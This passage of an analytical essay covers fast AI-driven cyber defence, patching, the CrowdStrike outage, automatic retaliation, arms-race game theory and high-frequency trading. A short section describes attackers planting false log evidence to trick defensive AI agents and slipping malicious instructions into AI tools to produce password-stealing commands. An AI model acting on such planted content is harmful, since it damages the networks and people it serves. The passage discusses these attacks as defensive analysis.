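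The run times matter as much as the success rate. Even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If the alarm sounds early, this is not a machine-speed event for a company that can contain an intruder within an hour of the first alarm. At a hospital whose computer staff are away from six in the evening until eight in the morning, the attack could be over before anyone looks. A weaker network would presumably fall sooner. The times are also shrinking, since GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours.

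The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards. It expects open models to reach similar ability during 2027, and criminals could run those without safeguards.

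### Why attackers can automate more freely

Defenders cannot yet hand as much to AI agents as attackers can, and Dave Chismon's September post for the NCSC explains why. An attacker's agent learns at once whether a step has worked, such as whether an exploit ran or malware contacted its owner, so it can try a thousand variations and keep the one that succeeds. A defender's agent that changes a firewall rule gets no such signal. If nothing happens afterwards, the rule may have stopped an intruder, the intruder may have moved elsewhere, or there may never have been one.

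Mistakes also do defenders more harm, because they act on working systems. Hutchins similarly argues that the defender's agent has the harder job, because the attacker's agent needs only one route to its goal, while the defender's has to work out where the intruder is, what he has taken and whether he has really gone, without interrupting the business or breaking the law.

According to Martin, Chismon therefore advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats for human analysts, and to keep improving their security by traditional means. He thinks nobody has yet worked out how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy. His agency is nevertheless building Cyber Shield, the national system of defensive agents that Computer Weekly described. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) also urge the European Union to invest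 in AI defences. These positions are compatible, because a government can fund research into defences that hospitals should not yet rely on.

Chismon's argument is strongest for actions on live systems. When defenders work on a copy of the network, or on software before its release, a failed attempt does them as little harm as it does an attacker, and they can often tell whether a change has worked.

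### Preparing defences and trusting agents with them

"Most cyber defense happens long before an attack," according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a survey of how AI might help each side. The paper's clearest example is configuration, which includes deciding who may open which files, which machines may connect to each other and when to require a second proof of identity. The American government's main catalogue of such controls is almost 500 pages long. Many of the tasks are easy, but there are too many of them for a small organisation. An AI model could do or check them without having to act faster than an attacker. Defenders could also run the attackers' own agents against the networks they protect to find out what would fail.

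Lohn doubts that AI will speed up every part of an attack. Copying data and encrypting a disk already run about as fast as the hardware allows, and language models are slower than ordinary programs. AI helps most with tasks that are slow now, such as finding flaws or working out how a program functions from its compiled code. Defenders can also add delays, such as requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes or encrypts important files. An intruder may choose to go slowly because moving quickly sets off alarms.

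Lohn also sees an advantage for defenders that partly offsets Chismon's point. They can give their agents as much computing power and information as they like. An intruder's agent must either rely on what it can use unnoticed on the victim's machines or exchange data with a distant server and risk detection. But more computing power does not make attacking and defending equally hard, and Lohn presents his assessments as preliminary.

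His most serious worry is that attackers could trick defensive agents. An agent with wide powers might stop programs, disconnect systems or wipe computers, so an attacker who can mislead it can use it to do damage. For example, an attacker might plant false evidence in a hospital's logs that the patient-record server is infected, and the agent would take the server offline. Related tricks already work on office software. CrowdStrike found that attackers had slipped malicious instructions into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations and made the tools produce commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

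An attacker can also trigger a simple quarantine rule on purpose, but the rule can do only one thing, which its owner knows in advance. An agent that can choose among many actions gives the attacker more actions to exploit. A cautious defender might let an agent read every alarm and isolate ordinary laptops, but leave the patient-record server to people or a tested rule.

The evidence so far does not establish the narrow claim that only an AI agent choosing its own response can provide an adequate defence. Good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that the NCSC saw, and the models in Zero Energy needed hours. A harder case would be a zero-day exploit that AI had prepared in secret and ordinary software then used everywhere within seconds. Even then, a defensive agent would have to recognise something new and act almost at once. Today's models may be too slow for that, so removing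 the flaw beforehand looks more promising.

### Faster fixes and slow installation

Finding and fixing software flaws suits AI because success is easy to check. If an input used to crash a program and no longer does, and the program still passes its other tests, the repair has probably worked. DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran a two-year contest for such systems called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software, without human help, for flaws that the organisers had planted. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11.

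A contest can't show how many of these patches would later cause problems in programs that depend on the repaired one. But software makers now do similar work every day. Google uses one AI agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

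Lohn notes, though, that installing a patch usually takes organisations much longer than writing it takes the software maker, because a patch may require a restart, change how people work or break something else. If a software maker takes ten days to write a patch and a hospital takes thirty to install it, cutting the writing time to 45 minutes reduces the total delay from forty days to about thirty. Lohn therefore expects AI to help more by testing how a patch will affect a particular network than by writing patches faster.

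Releasing a fix quickly but installing it slowly can make things worse for a time, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and AI can help them work backwards from it. The NCSC has forecast that by 2027 AI will almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The Record reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. In December the agency asked for patches on internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

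Installing updates quickly would have protected most of Slammer's victims, who had about six months to install the patch. It does nothing against a flaw that attackers use before the maker knows of it, and CrowdStrike reports that in 2025 attackers exploited 42 percent of vulnerabilities before public disclosure. It also leaves less time to check whether an update is safe.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

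On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed customers' Windows computers. The company's security program, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows, where it can monitor the whole system but where an error can crash the computer. CrowdStrike regularly sent Falcon small files of detection rules so that it could recognise new methods of attack quickly, and treated these files as less risky than changes to the program. One file that morning contained a rule that referred to a twenty-first input, but the program supplied only twenty, so Falcon tried to read memory that it should not have accessed and Windows crashed.

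CrowdStrike had automatic checks for such files, but an error in the checking software let this one through, and the company sent it to customers everywhere at once. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Withdrawing the file did not help most of these machines, because they crashed at every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, which took days.

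A defence caused this machine-speed event. No attacker was involved, and no AI agent made a decision. A fast system acted on millions of machines before anyone could see its effect on the first few. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to one percent of the machines and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases of this kind and lets customers choose when they receive new rules.

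Waiting leaves the last customers in the queue unprotected against a new attack for longer. An hour's delay would matter a great deal against a worm like Slammer but very little against the slower intrusions that make up most of a security team's work. The July file was a routine addition, and there was no emergency that required sending it to every customer within the hour. A company could keep a faster channel for emergencies if it decided beforehand what counts as one.

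The outage is also relevant to plans for national systems such as Cyber Shield. If thousands of organisations rely on the same agent, one mistake may affect them all at once, whereas a mistake by one company's own agent stays within that company's network.

### Blocking an attack and striking back

Every defence described so far acts on the defender's own computers, but some governments have considered going further. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency, told the magazine *Wired* about a programme called MonsterMind. He said the system would watch internet traffic for patterns that suggested a foreign attack and block the attack automatically, and that it could also attack the source in return with no person involved. The agency declined to comment, so the account rests largely on his word.

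Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other people's computers. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and an automatic counterattack might then hit a Russian hospital. Blocking carries less of this risk, because the defender needs to know only that the traffic is harmful. To strike back, the defender also needs to know who sent it, what else runs on the machine it came from and who depends on that machine.

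Defenders can seldom identify an attacker at machine speed. Attribution, as this work is called, can take months or years. Lohn thinks AI might shorten the process by piecing together scattered clues, but AI might also make attribution harder. Hackers from different countries who use the same AI tools leave similar traces, and an attacker can tell a model to imitate a known group's style.

Retaliation also adds little protection while an attack is under way. Once a defender has blocked the traffic or isolated the infected machines, damaging the attacker's computer prevents no further harm. An exception is a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines, which can overwhelm the victim's own filters, though internet providers can usually block part of it before it arrives. Governments sometimes disable the servers that criminals use to direct attacks, but those servers often stay in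 place long enough for officials to identify them, consider who else the operation might harm and approve it.

Supporters of automatic retaliation could answer that its purpose is deterrence, since attackers may hold back if they expect an immediate and certain reply. But deterrence works only if the reply reaches the right party. An attacker who can pose as someone else has less to fear from an automatic reply, and could even use it to start a fight between two governments. A delayed reply can also deter if the attacker believes it will come.

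Mistakes also harm different people. A company that wrongly quarantines a laptop can reconnect it within minutes and apologise to one employee, whereas a government that wrongly disables a foreign hospital has carried out an attack of its own and cannot control how the other country responds.

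## How one side's fast defence puts pressure on others

A country may react to a rival's fast system long before that system makes a mistake. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait. Navy A fears a surprise missile attack and wants only to protect its crews, so it lets its ships fire on suspected threats without an officer's approval. Navy B's captains, who used to have several minutes to answer a warning or turn away, now have seconds. B feels exposed, so it automates its ships too and deploys the software before it has finished testing. A's officers, now facing untested software, shorten their own checks to keep up.

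This is the race claim as a chain of events, and the chain breaks if any link fails:

| Step | What has to be true | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A automates | The system can harm B's forces | A automates only its decoys and repairs |
| B finds out | B sees the change or suspects it | From outside, a ship that waits for approval looks like one that doesn't |
| B is worse off | B has less time to decide, or loses to a faster rival | B keeps its ships out of range |
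| B automates | No other answer is as good | B adds armour, or agrees with A on a minimum distance |
| Both cut testing or review | The threat seems too urgent to wait | B tests for two years, as it would have done anyway |

Having less time to respond is a different pressure from losing to a faster rival. Researchers have measured the race between trading firms, which mainly face the pressure of losing to faster rivals, since a slow trader loses money but is in no danger of attack.

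The last step causes much of the harm, and there is some evidence that competition can lead to it. Hendrycks and colleagues give two examples from industry. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, set out to develop the Pinto in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out a new airliner to compete with Airbus, and inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes that killed 346 people. These cases show that competition can lead firms to skimp on safety, but they don't show how often this happens.

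If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, all five would happen about a third of the time. Someone who finds every step plausible can therefore still doubt the conclusion.

### Two versions of the choice

A simple game shows why B might automate even if both navies would prefer that neither did. Each navy either keeps human review or automates, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

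| | B keeps review | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A automates | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps review, A scores 4 by automating and 3 by keeping review. If B automates, A scores 1 by automating and 0 by keeping review. A therefore does better by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both automate and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

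Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 2. Perhaps B never meant to attack, so A gains little protection and has to live with its own software's false alarms. A's best choice then depends on p, the probability that B keeps review:

keeping review: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

automating: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

Keeping review is the better choice if 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means that p must be above 50 percent. Jervis describes this kind of game with Rousseau's stag hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But a hunter who expects someone else to chase a rabbit will chase one first.

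In the second game, assurance can persuade A not to automate. If B invites A's officers aboard to see that a person approves each shot, and this raises A's estimate of p from 40 to 60 percent, A's best choice changes from automating to keeping review. In the first game, the same visit would not change A's best choice, because even if A were certain that B would keep review, it would score 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. Changing that choice requires changing the scores, for example by penalising the navy that automates.

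Repetition can do this without an outside authority. Suppose the navies play the first game many times, and B responds to A's automation by automating for good. A then gains 4 at first but only 1 in each later round, so it does better by holding back if the chance of another round is at least one in three. This assumes that B notices and responds by the next round. If the chance of another round is 80 percent each time, A still does better by holding back if its advantage would last four rounds before B responded, but not if it would last five. Similarly, in a model of competing AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains by breaking a mutual slowdown. Automated weapons are a hard case because the change is easy to hide and a war may leave no later round in which to respond.

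Planners can also overlook restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. The memo compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built one, and concluded that Britain should build. It didn't mention the possibility that neither country would.

### Fear of the other side's fear

Two players who both prefer peace may still attack because each fears the other will. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, analysed how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side fears what the other fears, and whether this could happen to rational players who understood their predicament. Jervis gives the example of a police officer in a dark alley meeting a suspect who seems to be holding a weapon. Each might be glad to walk away, but each knows that the other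 may shoot out of fear.

How far such fears grow depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other's fear. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of two navies sees a 10 percent chance that the other will strike for reasons of its own, then adds 0.6 percentage points for every point of fear it attributes to the other. Its estimate rises from 10 to 16 percent, then to 19.6, and levels off at 25. If it adds 0.9 points instead, the estimate climbs towards 100, even though the navies began with no more hostility. Fast weapons can strengthen the reaction by making the first strike more decisive and by leaving less time for a telephone call.

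They can also make warnings less reliable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling points out that a warning system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, guarding against one generally makes the other more likely.

The time available affects how many false alarms a crew must accept. For example, a sensor might detect 90 percent of real attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless objects. If the crew waits for two independent readings to agree, false alarms fall to 1 in 10,000 harmless objects, but the crew detects only 81 percent of attacks. If an enemy missile leaves no time for a second reading, the crew must either accept a hundred times as many false alarms or risk not responding to a real attack. The other navy knows this and so has more reason to be afraid. But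 faster software could make both navies safer if it took the second reading in the time that people used to need for the first.

### Which defences alarm a rival

According to Jervis, whether a defence sets off these fears depends mostly on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis separates the cost of weapons from the benefit of striking first. If B can offset each dollar A spends on attack with 60 cents of defence, and A then needs only 36 cents to restore its position, each response is smaller than the last and the arms race soon ends. If B needs $1.20, spending keeps growing. The benefit of striking first matters more in a crisis, because a side that expects to lose by waiting may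 attack even though it would prefer peace.

Governments can misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced most European governments before 1914 that attack would win the next war, so once war seemed likely each army had a strong reason to move first. In the war itself, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. In the same crisis, each navy prepared to defend itself, because everyone knew what submarines, mines and coastal forts could do to an attacking fleet.

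The second condition can help even where attack is strong, because purely defensive weapons, like bars on a window, threaten nobody. Three fast defences differ in how far they meet the two conditions.

A software patch is about as harmless as a defence can be. It closes a hole in its owner's computers and cannot damage anyone else's, and a rival can install the same patch to protect itself. A rival that was using the hole to spy loses that access, but it has no new reason to fear an attack.

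An interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles, is harder to classify. A battery that protects a city from rockets is no threat to anyone who doesn't attack, but the same battery at a missile base may let its owner strike first and then block the retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the fear that AI could help build a missile defence good enough to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. A rival therefore has to judge interceptors by their range, numbers and location. Letting them fire without approval puts passing aircraft at risk, but doesn't by itself make them offensive weapons.

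An automatic counterattack does badly on both conditions. Its weapons could strike first equally well, and only a rule in its software limits them to counterattacking. B can count A's missiles by satellite, but it can't see that rule. B also has to worry about A's false alarms, not just A's intentions. If B thinks it could destroy the system in the first minutes of a war, it has a reason to attack the system in any serious crisis.

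Jervis's conditions help only states that would be content to be left alone. Between the world wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate and adopted a relaxed, unthreatening posture. This would have suited a Germany that wanted only security, but Hitler's Germany put its money and attention into finding a way to attack successfully.

### A model with many racers

In the two-player game, each side can choose only full review or none. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which any number of teams each choose how much safety to give up. They designed the model for teams trying to build the first powerful AI, but say it can apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

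Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

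The researchers looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team gains by changing its own choice. In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it would now win less safely, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

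s = μ / (en)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Two further formulas cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three with e at 1 and μ at 2, which means that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
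|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Their own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own victory riskier. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Then only weak teams skimp on safety, and in a large field a weak team seldom wins. Reducing enmity always reduces the danger. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the 60 percent in the table drops to 20 percent.

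Greater knowledge tends to increase the risk because a team can tell when cutting corners on safety would help it win. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes just enough risk to stop the runner-up from competing. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a narrower lead means less safety.

This is consistent with the case for assurance, because the two concern different kinds of information. In the model, teams learn how capable their rivals are but cannot check a rival's precautions or make an agreement. In the strait, it would help if A learned that B's officers still approve every shot, but it might do harm if both sides learned that their missiles are almost equally good. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy about capability can get in the way of building trust.

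The model omits much that matters for fast defences. It has one winner and one moment of danger, whereas two navies may operate automated ships side by side for decades, and either could cause an accident on any day. In the model, all teams also feel the same enmity, and nobody learns from a near miss. Its percentages follow from its assumptions and are not estimates of real risk. It is more useful for identifying what makes a race worse, and its results on enmity and narrow leads are plausible well beyond AI.

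### How people behave in a laboratory race

Real people may not calculate like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending in each round after that.

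Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. In their fullest statistical models, an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would make an unsafe choice in the next round.

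Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the effect of being ahead or behind was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The setting was also artificial, since a careless player endangered only himself. Still, players did respond to an opponent's unsafe choice, which is the step from A to B that the race claim depends on, even though they had no armies, no history of conflict and little at stake.

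### Whether faster war makes AI necessary

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a loop in which AI speeds up combat until only AI can keep up, and they illustrate it with a story. A new technology makes surprise attacks faster and harder to detect, and military leaders fear that their own procedures are too slow to respond. They reluctantly give AI systems more and more control over retaliation. They would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. Eventually a malfunction starts a war.

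The leaders in this story automate out of distrust. Trust would make no difference in the first game, so the story fits the second better. So credible inspections might have changed its ending.

The same paper gives the example of leaders who accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of defeat. Inspections would help less in this case, because the rival has presumably automated already. If extinction is worth 0, victory is worth 1, and automating always brings one or the other, then automating is worth 0.9 and refusing is worth 0.01 plus 0.99 times the value of defeat. The gamble is therefore rational only for leaders who value defeat at less than about 0.9. Someone who thinks that almost everything worth saving would survive a lost war, and that none of it would survive extinction, might value defeat at 0.95 and refuse.

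The argument also assumes that the speed of decisions sets the pace of war. This is true when a missile is seconds from a ship. But an army that plans an attack in one minute instead of an hour gains little if its fuel, ammunition and troops take two days to arrive. The argument is therefore most convincing for missile defence, electronic warfare and cyber operations, and least convincing for campaigns that depend on moving troops and supplies.

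### Doubts about the word "race"

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, argued in 2021 that there is no AI arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that build up weapons unusually fast in response to one another, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology and accounts for a small part of military spending. He still warned that the competition could speed up warfare beyond human control, and that belief in a race could alone lead competitors to cut corners on testing.

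In *Time* magazine in 2023, the AI researcher Katja Grace made a deeper objection, arguing that people who talk of an AI arms race may have the wrong game in mind. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints may break the ice under everybody, including himself. If she is right, the score for rushing alone is far below 4. And if two sprinters are sure to break the ice, it is better to hold back even when a rival runs. The comparison suits AI that could escape human control better than it suits a ship's automatic gun, whose failure might sink one ship but would leave most other people unharmed.

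Slow adoption is another reason for doubt. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives examples from American nuclear forces. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. When a rival needs a decade to respond, there is time to notice what is happening and negotiate. The delay is less reassuring where the weapon is already in service and a software update can remove the need for an officer's approval.

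### The danger of falling behind

Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, draw the opposite lesson from the same delays. Defence planners have relied on their own programmes moving at about the same speed as science and technology in the rest of the world. Generous and colleagues expect AI to speed up science and technology elsewhere and leave the defence programmes behind. A submarine designed to stay in service until late this century might then become vulnerable long before its replacement was ready. They recommend that the United States use AI on a large scale to look for new threats and keep a wide variety of weapons ready so that no single breakthrough could disarm it. They admit that this could provoke a destabilising arms race.

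Their argument is about research more than automatic firing. A country could study new threats intensively and still require an officer's approval for every shot. Their laboratory would also receive much of the new work, although that does not make the argument wrong.

In his 2024 essays on AI, which Rendall and colleagues discuss, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a different reason to stay ahead. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to make its systems safe. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team's safety rises with the size of its lead, which partly supports him. But chance decides the lead in that model. A country that instead gains its lead by dropping precautions has already given up some of the safety it wanted the lead for, and its rivals may drop their own precautions to catch up. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed China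 would not start a war to prevent an American victory.

Jervis recounts a similar dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union moved ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The two sides disagreed chiefly about how much a country would suffer by coming second. That is also the main question for fast defences, and the answer varies with the defence. A navy whose ships can't stop a new missile may lose its fleet in an afternoon, but a ministry that adopts an AI planning tool two years after its rival may lose very little.

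### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work, is not in any country's interest. They begin with a game like the first one above, in which two countries that both race score 2 each. They lower these scores to 1 because a race increases the risks of nuclear war, misuse and loss of control. Then they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a rival might steal the winner's models or stay close enough behind to avoid being dominated.

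Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is correct only in a narrow sense. A country that is certain of its rival's restraint scores 3 either way, but any doubt makes racing the better choice. With a 99 percent chance that the rival holds back, racing scores 2.98 on average and restraint 2.97. Trust can favour restraint only if the score for racing alone falls below 3. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and they discuss monitoring and sanctions that would lower that score further. If sanctions took away one more point, this would become the second game, in which restraint is the better choice once the rival is more than 50 percent likely to hold back.

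Their better argument is that a country's choice can influence its rival's. The simple game leaves this out because both players move at once. Suppose B watches A before deciding. Even with the original score of 4 for automating alone, A scores higher on average by holding back if doing so makes B more than 33 percentage points more likely to hold back too. For example, if B would hold back 70 percent of the time when A does, but only 20 percent of the time when A automates, A averages 2.1 by holding back and 1.6 by automating. The laboratory experiment suggests that such influence exists, but nobody has measured its size between states.

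Racing can therefore be a self-fulfilling prophecy, though both papers say it has not yet come true for AGI. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed to modest government investment, researchers still moving between countries and companies publishing their models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was racing, at least from its public statements and actions. They noted that Washington had allowed some advanced chips to be sold there, which would be odd in an all-out race. This is reasonable evidence against a national crash programme, which would be hard to hide, but it gives little indication of whether an army has quietly removed a human approval step from a weapon it already owns.

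Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. In both versions of the navies' game, a navy facing such a rival does better to automate, because it scores 1 instead of 0. But the score of 0 is based on the assumption that a navy with human review is helpless against an automated one. Armour, decoys and spreading ships over a wide area might raise that score to 1.5. In the second version of the game, the navy would then do better to keep requiring its officers' approval, whatever it expected its rival to do.

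## Financial markets: a measured speed race and the case for faster central banks

Share trading is easier to study than naval automation, because exchanges record orders to the millionth of a second. Navies keep secret how firing decisions are made on their ships, so nobody can measure how much one navy's automation speeds up another's. Economists have used the exchange records to measure a speed race that trading firms join partly to defend themselves. Markets have also had machine-speed events, which are part of the background to a recent argument that central banks need their own AI systems.

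### Why a standing offer has to be fast

On most exchanges a trader can leave a standing offer, such as an offer to sell 1,000 shares at £10.01, and anyone else can accept it at any moment. Market makers are firms that leave offers both to buy and to sell. One might offer to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01, earning two pence a share when one trader sells to it and another buys from it. This is useful because buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. Traders call a market liquid when they can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much.

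Suppose news makes the share worth £10.10. The market maker wants to withdraw its offer to sell at £10.01, and every other fast trader wants to accept it first and make nine pence a share. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If nine rivals see the news at the same instant and have equally good equipment, the market maker has one chance in ten of withdrawing in time. Otherwise, a rival buys at the old price, which traders call "sniping". Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that sniping results from the way exchanges process orders, since snipers need no secret information.

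A market maker that never snipes therefore still has to buy fast equipment to withdraw its own offers in time. But it could use the same equipment to snipe a rival's offers. The equipment fails Jervis's test for harmless defences, because rivals cannot tell whether a firm's new cable is for protection or attack, and they lose money either way if they stay slow. A market maker can also protect itself by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices, which passes the cost of sniping on to ordinary investors.

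Budish and his co-authors measured one such race using data from 2005 to 2011. They compared the E-mini, a futures contract that trades in Chicago, with SPY, a fund whose shares trade around New York. Both track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices were almost perfectly correlated over an hour but almost uncorrelated over a thousandth of a second, because that was too short for news from one city to reach the other. Whoever noticed a gap first could buy the cheaper product and sell the more expensive one at almost no risk.

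As traders became faster, the median gap shortened from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from a typical gap barely changed, although competition usually shrinks profits. The number of gaps rose and fell with market turbulence but showed no lasting decline. Gaps in this pair of products alone were worth an estimated $75 million a year. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster.

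No firm can end the race by itself. If one stops upgrading, its rivals win the price gaps it used to win and trade on its outdated offers before it can cancel them. All the firms would save money if none upgraded, but they are in the same position as the navies in the first game. Exchanges could change the rules, but many profit from the demand for speed by selling fast data feeds and space beside their own computers.

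### A race every minute in London

Ordinary market data cannot show how common such races are because they omit failed attempts. A trader who tries to accept an offer a moment too late changes nothing on the exchange's list of offers. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) therefore uses message data from the London Stock Exchange, which include the messages telling firms they were too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain about 2.2 billion messages, covering 43 trading days in the late summer and autumn of 2015. The paper counts a race when at least two participants tried to take the same offer at nearly the same time and at least one succeeded and one failed.

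The study found 537 races a day for an average share among Britain's 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). The New Zealand volunteers took more than 20,000 times as long to press a button at a signal. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange decided the result.

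Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in roughly a fifth of races, measured one second later. But together the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that investors would pay 17 percent less for liquidity without the races. The races cost an individual only about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade.

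These estimates come from nine weeks on one exchange and depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. With a window of up to three milliseconds, races account for 44 percent of volume. The study's worldwide estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. The $5 billion is the total at stake in these races, and much of it passes from slower traders to faster ones. The loss to society is what firms spend on cables, aerials and engineers to win it.

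The London records also suggest that defence is not the only reason to buy speed. A slow market maker does need it for protection, but the six firms that won 82 percent of the races also had plenty to gain from sniping. They accounted for about 80 percent of the sniping but had supplied only 42 percent of the offers that snipers took, so on balance they were taking money from everyone else. Four of the six were especially aggressive.

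### The case for fast trading

Defenders of fast trading reply that it has made trading cheaper, and Aquilina and colleagues agree that replacing people on trading floors with computers has clearly cut costs. A program can revise thousands of offers a second and needs no salary, so it can operate with a smaller gap between its buying and selling prices.

But most of that saving came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2005, the price gaps between Chicago and New York still lasted about a tenth of a second, and firms had yet to spend heavily on trading microseconds faster. Investors may therefore have gained a great deal from automation and very little from the later race to be fastest. A pension fund benefits from a market maker that reacts in a millisecond, but it gains nothing if two market makers then spend millions to react in half that time.

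The benefits also come mainly in normal times. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann, in their work on AI and financial crises, cite research which found that algorithmic trading generally improves liquidity in ordinary conditions, but that fast market makers struggle when many prices jump at once. A pension fund that usually trades at low cost may find no buyers when it most needs to sell.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

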